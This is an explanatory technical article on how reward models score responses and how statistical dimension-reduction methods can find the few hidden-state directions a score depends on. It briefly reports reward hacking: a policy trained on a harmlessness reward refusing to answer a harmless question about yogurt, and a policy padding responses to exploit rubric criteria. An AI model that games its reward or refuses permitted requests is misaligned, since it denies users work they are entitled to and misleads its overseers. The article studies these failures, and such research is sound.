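# Do learned preference reward models depend on only a few input directions?

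## How reward models are trained, and what it means to depend on a few directions

A preference reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score. Developers train it on human comparisons so that the responses people prefer get higher scores, then train a language model to write responses that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. The reward model converts each response into a list of several thousand numbers, which its last step reduces to the score. The list is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, and the score could respond to movement in every direction of that space or in only a handful. The number of directions affects how thoroughly people can inspect a reward model and what a language model trained on its score might get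 wrong.

### From comparisons to a score

Reward models are trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label recording which response the annotator preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models. When asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer, which is more accurate, longer and clearer about its limits, but the label does not record which of these qualities led to that choice.

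To turn labels into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Only the gap enters the formula. Adding ten points to every score changes no prediction, so a single score means nothing by itself. Training then minimises the average, over all pairs, of the loss

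−log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected)).

The loss is about 0.05 when the chosen response leads by three points and about 3.05 when it trails by three. Developers most commonly make a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) spells out the formula's assumptions about annotators: each response has a fixed true value, each annotator perceives that value shifted by a personal bias, and the difference between the biases on two responses follows a logistic distribution. (A Gaussian distribution would give a slightly different curve, known as the Thurstonian model.) The paper also points out that Bradley-Terry suits tournaments, where each player meets many others, better than preference data. One public arena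 for chatbots ranked 130 models from more than 1.7 million comparisons, but a response in preference data typically appears in only one comparison, which is far too little to estimate a separate score for it. The reward model has to predict the score from features that responses share, so its predictions depend heavily on which features it uses.

Those features come from a pretrained language model. For each token (a word or piece of a word) and at each layer, the network computes a vector of activations, the hidden state. Developers remove the final part that predicts the next token and attach a reward head, usually one weight vector w applied to the last layer's hidden state at the last token:

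r(x, y) = w · h + b.

*CRISP* (2026), a project on reward models for cultural propriety, gives exactly this form and trained both the head and the whole network beneath it. Liu and colleagues report that the vector h has 4,096 entries in LLaMA 7B and 8,192 in LLaMA 70B. Training only the head, with the network frozen, would be ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two hidden states.

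### How the score shapes a language model

The language model under training is called the policy. It writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The standard objective also charges for moving away from the starting point:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

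Here π is the policy and π_ref is the reference policy, a frozen copy of the language model from before reward training. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference policy's, and the coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty on that movement. Some experiments omit this penalty. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives this objective but sets β to zero in its experiments.

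Best-of-n sampling uses the reward model's score without changing the policy. A developer draws n responses to a prompt, scores each and keeps the highest-scoring one. If four responses score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the developer keeps the first. The choice depends only on the order of the scores, which is why Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs to rank responses correctly but need not recover their true values.

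Both methods look for high scores, which stand in for what people want. Reward hacking means raising the learned score while what it was meant to measure stays the same or falls. The KL penalty is partly a defence against this, since, according to Liu and colleagues, a policy that drifts far from the reference policy may exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving. A clear example comes from the experiments in *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), where policies trained with a heavy weight on harmlessness refused to answer "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The harmlessness reward model used in training gave such refusals positive scores, while a second reward model not used in training penalised them.

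Scalar reward models, which output a single number, are no longer the only way to score responses in training. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and code, developers mostly use the program. For other tasks, many now have a language model act as a judge and write out a verdict, often against a rubric, a list of explicit criteria. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports dropping scalar reward models for hard-to-check tasks and using the policy itself as the judge. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) also uses a judge, but trains it on preference pairs with a loss much like the one above. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, teaches instruction-following with code checks for whatever a program can verify and a judge for the remaining criteria in its rubrics. Judges can be hacked too. When the Rufus-Air team added optional criteria to its rubrics, the policy began to write long, redundant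 responses. According to Yin and colleagues, RLHF with a learned reward model is now used mainly for open-ended conversation, and production pipelines often combine it with training on checkable answers.

The main argument for scalar reward models is that they cost less than judges, though there is also some evidence that they still work well as a training signal. Sources disagree about which is more accurate. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes judges as more accurate and much more expensive, whereas Lambert says they tend to trail scalar reward models on reward-model benchmarks. *RRC* (2026) may explain part of the disagreement. It found that, with the same preference data, judges ranked responses much better than scalar reward models but brought only marginal gains when their output served as the score in reinforcement learning.

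Yin and colleagues compared a scalar reward model with checkers by training copies of one small model on 5,000 prompts each. With the reward model and chat prompts, the policy reached a 61.2% win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended requests. With a rule-based checker and mathematics prompts, it reached 29.9%, though the two policies' scores on a mathematics benchmark differed by less than a point. Much of the win-rate gap came from the prompts, because replacing the checker with the reward model on the same mathematics prompts added only 4.4 points. On a broader set of questions from the web, replacing a model-based checker with the reward model added 12.7 points. A language model judged the win rates, so they reflect its estimate of human preferences.

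### What "a few directions" means

A multi-index model is a function of many inputs that depends on them only through a few linear combinations. Bruna and Hsu (2025), in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models*, give the general definition, which for a reward model and a hidden state h of dimension d becomes

r(h) = g(b₁·h, …, b_k·h), with k far below d.

Each b is a direction, and each product b·h is an index, a number that measures how far the hidden state lies along that direction. The link function g maps the k indices to a score and can be arbitrarily nonlinear. When k = 1, the function is a single-index model. k is the smallest number of directions that works, since useless ones could always be added. The individual directions are not unique, because rotating them among themselves and adjusting g to match gives the same function. Only the subspace they span is fixed, and sufficient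 dimension reduction is the branch of statistics that estimates such subspaces from data.

Take a toy hidden state with three entries: accuracy a, length l and candour c. (Real hidden states do not come with labelled axes.) Suppose the learned score is

r = 2a + l.

This is a single-index model with direction (2, 1, 0), where the zero means that the reward doesn't depend on candour. If length helped only up to a limit, say r = 2a + min(l, 3), the reward still wouldn't depend on candour, but no single weighted sum of the features would determine it, so k would be 2.

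Suppose that people value 2a + c, so accuracy and candour matter but length itself does not. Candour is then an ignored direction, because the hidden state can move along it without changing the score. Length is a misweighted direction, because the score changes with it, but by the wrong amount. Compare two equally accurate responses with a = 1. The first is short and candid (l = 0, c = 1), and the second is long and overconfident (l = 3, c = 0). Their true values are 3 and 2, but their scores under r = 2a + l are 2 and 5, so the reward model predicts with 95% probability that people prefer the worse response.

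A reward model can rightly ignore a direction that nobody cares about. If people are indifferent between British and American spelling, switching from one to the other should not change the score. But a model can also ignore a direction because it gives a feature the wrong weight. Under r = 2a + l, a response that gains one unit of accuracy and loses two units of length keeps the same score, although people would value it more. The model ignores the direction (1, −2, 0) because length has the wrong weight. Whether an error looks like an ignored direction or a wrong weight therefore depends partly on which directions one examines.

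Whether a direction is undetermined depends on the preference data, not on the fitted score. If the preferred answer about South Africa is one unit higher than the other on accuracy, length and candour, the loss for that pair depends only on the sum of the three weights. Weights of (2, 1, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (2, 0, 1) all give a lead of three points, although the second set rewards length alone and the third matches people's true preferences. If every pair looked like this one, no amount of data would separate the three. Real datasets are more varied, but the problem remains for any direction along which paired responses hardly differ. Liu and colleagues note that comparisons can identify only those directions of the weight vector that affect differences in reward. The pretrained network, the initial weights and the training algorithm determine the rest. If the weight along an undetermined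 direction comes out as zero, the direction is also ignored. If it comes out as some arbitrary number, the direction is probably misweighted.

All three kinds of direction can lead to bad behaviour. Training moves the policy the wrong way along a misweighted direction. For example, if longer responses score higher, training produces longer responses. An ignored direction doesn't affect the score, so training doesn't directly push the policy along it, but there is also no penalty if candour falls while the policy gains points elsewhere. Whether candour does fall depends on the reference policy and on how the three features vary together in its responses. An undetermined direction may cause trouble late in training, once the policy starts to write responses unlike any in the preference data, because their scores then depend on a weight that no annotator's judgement set.

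The yogurt refusals look like misweighting, since the score went up for something people do not want. We cannot tell from the scores alone how the error arose. Annotators may have favoured refusals too broadly, or the preference pairs may have included too few harmless questions for the model to learn how to score refusals of them.

### Why the number of directions matters

*RightDiff* (2026) criticizes scalar reward models for giving no explicit account of why one response beats another, a familiar weakness. A score that depends on only a few directions would partly supply that account. With k = 2, an auditor could plot the whole link function as a surface, read the responses at either end of each direction, and check whether the score rises where it should. The auditor might then notice that the model rewards refusals in general before anyone trained a policy on it. With k = 400, nobody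 could do this by hand. A few directions are also easier to locate, because the number of samples needed grows roughly in proportion to d times k, according to Bruna and Hsu's estimate.

Depending on so few directions could also be dangerous. If k is 5 and the hidden state has 4,096 dimensions, the score does not change when the hidden state moves only within the other 4,091. Most of those dimensions may hold nothing anyone cares about. But people care about accuracy, candour, tone, safety, whether the response did what they asked, and much else that varies with the prompt, and five numbers may not be enough to represent all of it.

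The number of directions a reward model depends on can differ from the number of considerations that affect its score. A linear reward head computes r = w · h + b, so the score is by construction a single-index model of the last hidden state h. It depends on one direction, w, whether the reward model is good or bad. The earlier layers may have combined dozens of considerations into that direction, or very few. A claim that a reward model depends on a few directions therefore means little unless it specifies which vector the directions belong to, and at which layer.

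## Which input and which layer the question is about

With a linear head, the score depends on only one direction of the last hidden state h, because moving h at right angles to the weight vector w doesn't change the score. This is true for any nonzero w, including the random one that training often starts from, so it isn't evidence of what the model has learned. The answer can be quite different for other heads and for earlier layers.

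### What one direction can contain

Training can encode much of what a reward model learns along a single direction of its final hidden state. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured the reward head's weight vector, w, in four trained Llama and Qwen models and found its length still close to its initial value of 1. For each preference pair, the loss pushes the chosen response's hidden state along w and the rejected response's the opposite way. The earlier layers can therefore do much of the learning by arranging responses along an existing axis.

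Training also changes the head. Its update for each pair is the difference between the two hidden states, multiplied by the size of the prediction error. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) points out that pairs whose hidden states lie close together therefore produce small updates, even when the model distinguishes the two responses poorly. In its example, reasoning pairs receive weaker updates than safety pairs and so end up under-trained.

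Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, show how several attributes can share one direction. They edited only w in five scalar reward models. For each attribute, such as length, confidence or sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them), they estimated the direction C in which hidden states tend to move as the attribute increases. They then removed part of w's component along C:

w′ = w − λ · (w·C / C·C) · C,

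where λ sets the strength of the correction. On RM-Bench-Hard, a benchmark where the worse response has the more attractive style, the best single correction for each model raised average accuracy from 52.5% to 58.7%, and combining several raised it to 60.8%. The edited models still depend on one direction, w′, and their hidden states are the same as before. The information needed for better rankings was already there, but the original w had misweighted it.

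### Heads that use more than one direction

Many language models, including the Llama and Qwen families, rescale the final vector to a standard length before it reaches the head. Call the vector before this step u. Leaving out constants and learned scale factors, the score becomes

r = (w · u) / ‖u‖,

where ‖u‖ is the length of u. Take w = (1, 0). The vector (3, 4) has length 5 and scores 0.6, while (3, 0) has length 3 and scores 1, although w · u is 3 in both cases. Moving u at right angles to w now changes the score. Under the strict definition of a multi-index model, the score depends on every direction of u, because the length does. Yet two numbers, w · u and ‖u‖, determine it completely, and if lengths vary little in the data, w · u alone comes close. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for studying the internals of reward models, treats the normalisation as absorbed into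 w, which is exact only when the length is fixed.

The length of h can also affect the score without adding a direction. Hong and colleagues write the score as ‖w‖ · ‖h‖ · cos ψ, where ψ is the angle between w and h, and argue that reward models overfit because training makes ‖h‖ too variable. At a fixed angle, a longer h does get a more extreme score. But when the head acts directly on h, length and angle affect the score only through ‖h‖ cos ψ, the projection of h on w, which is still a single index.

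A two-layer head can use many directions of h. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, use

r = w₂ · SiLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂,

where SiLU is a smooth nonlinear function applied to each entry. In their model h has 2,560 entries and W₁ has 1,024 rows, so the score depends on at most 1,024 directions. The trained head may use far fewer, for instance if many of the rows are nearly parallel.

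It is less clear that reward models benefit from the additional directions. *BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared heads for a reward model that handles both text and images. On VL-Reward Bench, a linear head reached 71.2% accuracy and a two-layer head with SiLU reached 76.5%. A two-layer head without a nonlinear function, which still uses one direction because two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one, reached 71.7%. This suggests that the nonlinearity helped. However, heads with three and four SiLU layers scored 71.4% and 69.1%, about the same as the linear head or worse, so the gain may have as much to do with ease of training as with the number of directions.

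ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, uses several directions by design. Its linear layer predicts 19 ratings from h, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Most of these ratings rose with verbosity, so the developers subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from each to remove the correlation. A second network, the gate, converts the hidden state at the prompt's last token into 19 non-negative weights that sum to one. The score is the weighted sum of the corrected ratings:

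R = Σᵢ gᵢ(prompt) · (rᵢ − cᵢ · r_verbosity).

Suppose there were only two ratings, safety and helpfulness, and no verbosity correction. A refusal gets 9 for safety and 1 for helpfulness, and a full answer gets 3 and 8. For a dangerous request, the gate might assign a weight of 0.8 to safety and 0.2 to helpfulness, which gives the refusal a total of 7.4 and the answer 4.0. For a mathematics question, the weights might be 0.1 and 0.9, which gives the refusal 1.8 and the answer 7.5.

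For any one prompt the weights are constants, so ArmoRM's score again depends on one direction of h. This matters because policy training and best-of-n sampling both compare responses to the same prompt. Across prompts the direction changes, but it always lies in the space spanned by at most 19 directions. If the input also includes the prompt's hidden state, the score can depend on many more directions, since the gate's first layer has 1,024 units and can respond to as many directions of that vector. Nadaf notes that ArmoRM has no single reward direction, and the library uses the mean of the 19 by default, which is a convenient summary but may not be the direction ArmoRM uses for any actual prompt.

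ArmoRM also gives some evidence that directions a linear head does not use can hold useful information. Its developers froze the network of an ordinary single-score reward model and trained only the new linear layer and the gate. The score on RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models, rose from 83.6 to 89.0. The additional training data may explain part of the gain, but the frozen network's hidden states must already have contained whatever information the new layers used.

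### Going back through the layers

A toy network shows why the number can change from one layer to the next. Suppose that the hidden state just before the last layer has two entries, h₁ for accuracy and h₂ for relevance. The last layer multiplies them, and the head returns the product:

r = h₁h₂.

The score depends on one direction in the last hidden state, which contains the product h₁h₂ as an entry, and on two directions one layer earlier. When h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, a small change in h₂ alters the score, so a direction that never affects the score cannot involve h₂. The same argument at h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1 rules out h₁, which leaves no such direction.

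One layer further back, the number of directions may rise again or fall. If h₁ and h₂ are each the product of two different features, the score is a product of four features and depends on four directions. If h₁ and h₂ both equal the same feature e, the score is e² and depends on one direction. The single direction at the head therefore puts no useful limit on the number at earlier layers, which has to be measured.

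Measuring how many directions the score depends on is harder at a middle layer than at the end, because the input includes every token's hidden state. Later attention layers still combine the last token's state with the others. For a text of 1,000 tokens and hidden states of 4,096 entries, the full input has about four million entries. A study can use only the last token's state, but it then measures how well that state predicts the score, and the prediction will generally be imperfect however many directions it uses.

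Nadaf's Reward Lens projects the last token's hidden state at each layer onto the head's direction, w, which is possible because all the layers have the same width. This measures how far two responses have separated along w by that layer. But an earlier layer may store the relevant information along other directions, which later layers then convert into movement along w. So even if the gap along w is small halfway through the network, the score may still depend on what the hidden state contains there.

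A reward model probably depends on many directions in the token embeddings, the vectors that represent words before any processing. Whether "Jacob Zuma" is a good answer depends on the question, and the effect of "not" depends on the words around it. It is hard to see how a few weighted sums of the embeddings could capture these dependencies, although it is mathematically possible.

An auditor may prefer to describe the input by named attributes, such as length, confidence and formatting. The number of attributes need not match the number of directions. For example, the toy score r = 2a + l has two attributes but one direction. Attributes also overlap, as ArmoRM's ratings did with verbosity, and a list of them may omit something that affects the score. The attributes that matter can also vary with the data. Liu, Miao and colleagues rank the attributes separately for each dataset, by how strongly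 the score varies with each one and how much correcting for it changes the scores.

### Other meanings of "low-rank"

Several other results describe reward models as low-rank or low-dimensional, but they concern different objects.

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, restrict the network's parameters. Their method, PreferenceEKF, trains small reward models for simulated robots and mazes while the weights vary only within a 200-dimensional subspace. This makes it cheap to keep track of which reward functions remain plausible and to choose the next comparison accordingly. It does not limit the directions of the input. A model with one adjustable parameter θ, such as

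r = θ(h₁² + h₂² + … + h_d²),

depends on all d of them. The subspace need not reflect anything about preferences either, since a random one worked as well as one derived from earlier training steps, or better, once it had enough dimensions. Most of the experiments used networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, and Zhou and Biyik consider it unclear whether the method would work for reward models built on large language models.

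Low-rank weight updates also concern parameters. To train a large model with fewer resources, developers often keep a weight matrix W fixed and add the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes Wh + BAh for an input h. Yang and colleagues trained the network beneath their two-layer head this way, with rank 64. The added term depends on at most 64 directions of the layer's input, but W still passes on the others, so the score can depend on them too.

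Research on personalisation looks for a small number of factors behind the differences between users. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, model each user's reward as a weighted sum of base rewards that all users share. On PRISM, with 40 answers per user, they found diminishing returns beyond six base rewards, although they had to add preferences from language models playing the part of users. This number reflects how people differ, so if everyone had identical tastes, one base reward would be enough, however complicated those tastes were. The base rewards come from a linear head on the last hidden state, so six of them use at most six directions there. The result does not establish how many directions they use at earlier layers.

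Lee, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, come closer to a multi-index model. LoCo-RLHF, their framework, describes a user by a vector of traits x, such as age and education, and a prompt and response by a vector of features φ. The reward is xᵀΘφ, where the matrix Θ records how traits and features interact. If Θ has rank 3, the features affect everyone's reward through the same three weighted sums. With 20 traits and 29 features, as in one of their simulations, this reduces the number of parameters from 580 to about 147. But Lee and colleagues assume the low rank and do not test whether human preferences have it. They built it into their simulated users and into an experiment with real language-model responses, which used the scores of ten existing reward models as features.

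An older result concerns rewards for single tokens. In *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*, Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024) studied a table of these rewards, with a row for each unfinished text and a column for each possible next token. They trained small reward models on toxic comments and product reviews and found that the table's rank tended to stay below the model's width of 764 and far below the vocabulary size.

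A low-rank table does not imply that the score depends on few directions. If every token had a fixed reward regardless of context, the table would have rank one, yet the reward could be any function of the token's embedding. Sparse data can also make a low rank look adequate, because a table of rank one always fits when each unfinished text appears with only one next token. Conversely, Troshin and colleagues show that a simple rule about which surnames may follow which first names can force the table to have full rank. They also define the rank to a stated error as the smallest rank that reproduces the known entries to within that error. On their training data, a rank below the model's width was enough for a mean squared error of one millionth, and a rank below 256 was enough for one thousandth.

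### Effective dimension at a layer, on a distribution, to an accuracy

The number of input directions needs the same kind of qualification. Let h be the hidden state at a chosen layer, D a distribution of prompts and responses, and ε the share of the score's variance that one is willing to leave unexplained. The effective dimension is the smallest k for which some directions b₁, …, b_k and some function g satisfy

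E_D[(r − g(b₁·h, …, b_k·h))²] ≤ ε · Var_D(r).

Consider the toy network r = h₁h₂ with ε = 1%. If h₁ varies evenly between 0 and 10, and h₂ varies independently between 0.9 and 1.1, the single index h₁ + 5h₂ reproduces about 99.7% of the variance in r, so the effective dimension is 1. If both vary evenly between 0 and 10, the best single index, h₁ + h₂, reproduces only about 96%, so the effective dimension is 2 for the same network. Training a policy can change the distribution in much the same way, so an effective dimension measured on the reference policy's responses may not hold for the responses the policy in training writes later.

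The share of overall score variance that a reduced score explains can be a misleading measure of its accuracy, because it includes differences between prompts, while the preference loss depends only on score gaps between responses to the same prompt. If easy questions get high scores whatever the response, a direction that identifies easy questions could explain much of the variance without helping to rank two responses to the same prompt. Better measures are the error in the score gaps within each prompt, or the share of response pairs that the reduced score puts in the same order as the full score.

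## How sufficient dimension reduction finds the directions

Measuring a reward model's effective dimension requires finding the directions b₁, …, b_k without knowing the link function g. Statisticians have worked on this problem for more than thirty years. Most of their methods avoid estimating g by computing a summary of the data, such as an average or a covariance, that must lie in the subspace these directions span, whatever g is. But the summary can miss part of that subspace, and different methods miss different directions.

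### The central subspace and the central mean subspace

Let y be an outcome, such as a reward model's score, and let P_S h be the projection of the hidden state h onto a subspace S. The central subspace is the smallest S for which

y is independent of h, given P_S h.

Anyone who knows the projection can learn nothing more about y from the rest of h. Cook and Li (2002), in *Dimension Reduction for Conditional Mean in Regression*, introduced a less demanding target, the central mean subspace. This is the smallest S for which

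E(y | h) = E(y | P_S h),

so the projection only has to determine the average of y. Suppose y = 2h₁ + h₃e, where e is random noise with mean zero. The average depends on h₁ alone, but the spread also depends on h₃. The central subspace therefore contains both directions, and the central mean subspace contains only the first.

The distinction doesn't matter for a reward model's final hidden state, because h determines the score exactly. It also doesn't matter for a binary preference label, because the probability of one answer fixes the whole distribution. It can matter at a middle layer if one looks only at the last token. The other tokens then act like noise, and some directions might affect how variable the score is without affecting its average.

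Neither subspace has to exist. Cook and Li define the central mean subspace as the intersection of all the subspaces that are sufficient for the average, but that intersection may not be sufficient. They note that the central mean subspace exists when the possible inputs form an open, convex set. Hidden states rescaled to a fixed length don't form such a set, because they lie on the surface of a sphere. If that length is 1 and r = h₁², then r also equals 1 − h₂² − … − h_d². The first direction alone is sufficient, and so are all the others together, but these two subspaces share no direction, so their intersection is insufficient. There is still a smallest number of directions that is sufficient, which here is one.

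### Slicing the scores

The methods are easiest to compare on one small example. Take ten independent standard normal inputs and let

r = 2h₁ + h₂².

The score depends on only two directions, the first two of the ten input axes. The variance of r is 6, of which h₁ contributes 4 and h₂ contributes 2.

Li (1991), in *Sliced Inverse Regression for Dimension Reduction*, proposed predicting each input from the score instead of predicting the score from the inputs. With ten inputs, this replaces one ten-dimensional problem with ten one-dimensional problems. The method first standardises the inputs so that each has mean zero and variance one and no two are correlated. It then sorts the data by score, cuts them into slices, and averages the inputs within each slice. A principal component analysis of these slice means finds the directions along which they vary most, and a final step converts those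 directions back to the original scale.

In the example one can work out what narrow slices would contain:

| Score r | Mean of h₁ | Mean of h₂ | Variance of h₁ | Variance of h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1.20 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 1.30 | 0 | 1.00 | 3.41 |

The other eight inputs have mean 0 and variance 1 in every slice. The mean of h₁ rises with the score, so sliced inverse regression finds the first direction. The mean of h₂ is zero in every slice, because values such as h₂ = 2 and h₂ = −2 give the same score and cancel out. The method therefore misses the second direction, and more data would not help. Li points out this failure, which occurs whenever the score and the inputs are both symmetric in some direction.

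Even without such symmetry, later directions can be hard to estimate. Li simulated y = x₁(x₁ + x₂ + 1) plus noise, with ten inputs and 400 observations, and measured the squared correlation between each estimated index and the true ones. For the first direction, it was about 0.9 at both noise levels. For the second, it fell from between 0.75 and 0.80 to about 0.5 when the noise doubled.

Cook and Weisberg (1991), in a comment published with Li's paper, proposed using the variances within the slices as well. Their sliced average variance estimate sums, over slices,

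(I − Var(h | slice))²,

where I is the identity matrix, and takes the leading eigenvectors. For irrelevant inputs the variance is 1 in every slice, so the difference is zero. For h₂ it is 0.61 in the low slice of the table and −2.41 in the high one. The square is essential, because without it the positive and negative differences for h₂ would average to exactly zero. With it, the method finds both h₁ and h₂.

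Cook and Weisberg tested this on 120 simulated observations of a squared index, y = (μ + b·z)². With μ = 0, which makes the dependence symmetric, sliced inverse regression missed the true direction by 88 degrees, out of a maximum of 90, while the variance method missed by less than one. With μ = 8, where y is nearly linear in the index, both methods were within a degree. In real data on the yield of a cotton dye, the first direction from sliced inverse regression showed no clear relationship with yield, while the first from the variance method showed an obvious quadratic trend.

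### Average curvature

A year later Li proposed a different summary, in *On Principal Hessian Directions for Data Visualization and Dimension Reduction* (1992). The Hessian is the matrix of a function's second derivatives, and its eigenvectors give the directions in which the function curves most. If the score does not depend on a direction, it has no curvature there, so every direction in which the average Hessian shows curvature involves the right subspace. For standard normal inputs, a result called Stein's lemma gives

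E[Hessian of r] = E[(r − E r) · hhᵀ],

so one can estimate the average Hessian from a weighted covariance without computing any derivatives.

In the example, the only non-zero second derivative comes from h₂² and equals 2, so the average Hessian is diag(0, 2, 0, …, 0). The method therefore finds h₂ but misses h₁, the opposite of sliced inverse regression. It misses h₁ because h₁ enters linearly and adds no curvature, even though it contributes twice as much variance as h₂.

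Ordinary least squares finds the missing direction. By Stein's lemma again, the average of r times h equals the average gradient, which here is (2, 0, …, 0). Cook and Li show that one can combine the two methods by fitting a linear regression, finding principal Hessian directions in its residuals, and adding the regression's own direction. In the example, the regression gives the first direction and the residual, h₂² − 1, gives the second. *On relative efficiency of principal Hessian directions* (Cheng and Zhu, 2017) shows that using residuals also gives a smaller asymptotic variance in quadratic regressions like this one.

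Cook and Li's method, iterative Hessian transformation, needs weaker assumptions about the inputs. It starts from the least-squares direction and repeatedly multiplies it by the weighted covariance above, adding each new vector to the estimated subspace. In this example, the first multiplication gives diag(0, 2, 0, …) times (2, 0, 0, …), which is zero, so the method stops after finding only h₁.

Combining the average slope with the average curvature can also miss a direction. Bruna and Hsu give the link function g(z) = z³ − 3z, whose average first and second derivatives are both zero for a standard normal z. Sliced inverse regression would detect that direction, since only inputs with z above 2 have scores above 2.

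### Gradients

The average gradient misses h₂ because the slope 2h₂ is positive as often as it is negative. Squaring the slopes before averaging prevents the cancellation. The gradient outer product is the matrix

M = E[∇r(h) ∇r(h)ᵀ],

and its leading eigenvectors are the directions to which the score is most sensitive. In the example ∇r = (2, 2h₂, 0, …, 0), so M has diagonal entries 4 and E[4h₂²] = 4, and the off-diagonal entry E[4h₂] is zero. M is therefore diag(4, 4, 0, …, 0), and the method finds both directions and nothing else.

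Bruna and Hsu explain why this works in general. By the chain rule, every gradient of a multi-index model lies in the span of b₁, …, b_k. If some direction in that span were perpendicular to all the gradients, the score would never change along it, and a smaller subspace would be enough. The argument requires a differentiable link function and indices that range over a convex set, but the inputs don't have to be normally distributed.

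M can miss a direction when r is not differentiable. If r = 1 when h₁ is positive and −1 otherwise, the gradient is zero almost everywhere, so M is zero, though slicing would find h₁. A smooth but very steep step causes almost the same problem, because a sample may contain few points on the slope.

Li noted in 1991 that the slopes lie in the right subspace, but thought the main difficulty would be estimating derivatives in many dimensions. The number of samples that simple local methods need can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Later work reduced this number. The regression methods that Xia and colleagues published in 2002, which include an outer product of estimated gradients, target the central mean subspace, according to *Belted and Ensembled Neural Network for Linear and Nonlinear Sufficient Dimension Reduction* (Tang and Li, 2025). To recover the whole central subspace,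 one can apply such a method to many transformations of the outcome, such as whether y is below each of a series of thresholds, and combine the results.

Reward models avoid the main difficulty, which is estimating the gradient of an unknown function. The score is a known function, so backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in training, gives its exact gradient at any hidden state. Only the average over the data has to be estimated. If the function of interest is what people actually prefer, the gradient must still be estimated, because backpropagation can't be applied to human judgments.

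### Recovering the subspace with kernel regression

Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*, study this harder case, where one has only samples of the function. The procedure they study fits the data by kernel ridge regression, which predicts each outcome from those of similar training inputs and penalises complicated fits. It then takes the top k eigenvectors of the fitted function's gradient outer product. They prove that the span of these eigenvectors can converge to the right subspace while the fitted function still predicts badly.

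The theorem assumes that each of the d inputs is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and that the outcome is a polynomial of fixed degree in a fixed number of indices, plus normal noise. The kernel must depend on the inner product of two inputs and satisfy some regularity conditions, which standard polynomial, exponential and Gaussian kernels meet in this setting. With n = d^(p+δ) samples, where p is a whole number and δ is between 0 and 1, kernel regression learns roughly the part of the polynomial up to degree p and misses the rest. If the gradients of that part cover every relevant direction, the outer product recovers the subspace as d grows.

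One of Zhu and colleagues' test functions is

z₁z₂ + ½(z₁² − 1)(z₂² − 1).

Its first term has degree 2 and already involves both indices. With somewhat more than d² samples, the method can find both, but the fit misses the degree-4 term, which accounts for about half of the variance. Kernel regression would need about d⁴ samples to predict that term.

For r = 2h₁ + h₂² there is no such advantage. With between d and d² samples, kernel regression learns only the linear part, whose gradient points along h₁, and finding the second direction takes more than d², by which point the regression can learn the whole function. For a hidden state with 4,096 entries, d² is about 17 million. (The theorem describes how the requirement grows with d, so this is only a rough guide to an actual sample size.)

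The last assumption is that no single input accounts for too much of the subspace. The example as written violates this, since h₂ is a single input. If h₂ is always +1 or −1, then h₂² is always 1 and the score no longer depends on h₂. The comparison above therefore applies only if h₁ and h₂ are weighted sums of many inputs. Zhu and colleagues also ran simulations with 100 inputs in which each index involved only about four, and with normal inputs. They conclude that the method probably works more widely than the theorem guarantees.

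The simulations also repeated the procedure for five rounds, using each estimate to stretch the inputs along the directions that seemed to matter before fitting again. This method, called the recursive feature machine, improved both the subspace and the predictions. Bruna and Hsu describe an earlier application to photographs of smiling and unsmiling faces, where the leading eigenvectors emphasised the pixels around the eyes and mouth. The theorem doesn't directly cover hidden states, which are neither independent nor limited to two values, but it does show that a model can predict badly and still give a good estimate of the subspace.

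### Which conditions hidden states are likely to break

The slicing and curvature methods depend on how the inputs are distributed. Sliced inverse regression assumes the linearity condition, which says that given the true indices b₁·h, …, b_k·h, the expected value of any other weighted sum of the inputs is a linear function of those indices. This holds for any elliptical distribution, such as the normal, whose contours of equal density are ellipsoids. The variance and Hessian methods also need the spread of the other inputs to stay constant as the indices change, although for the Hessian method it is enough that the spread does not vary systematically with the outcome.

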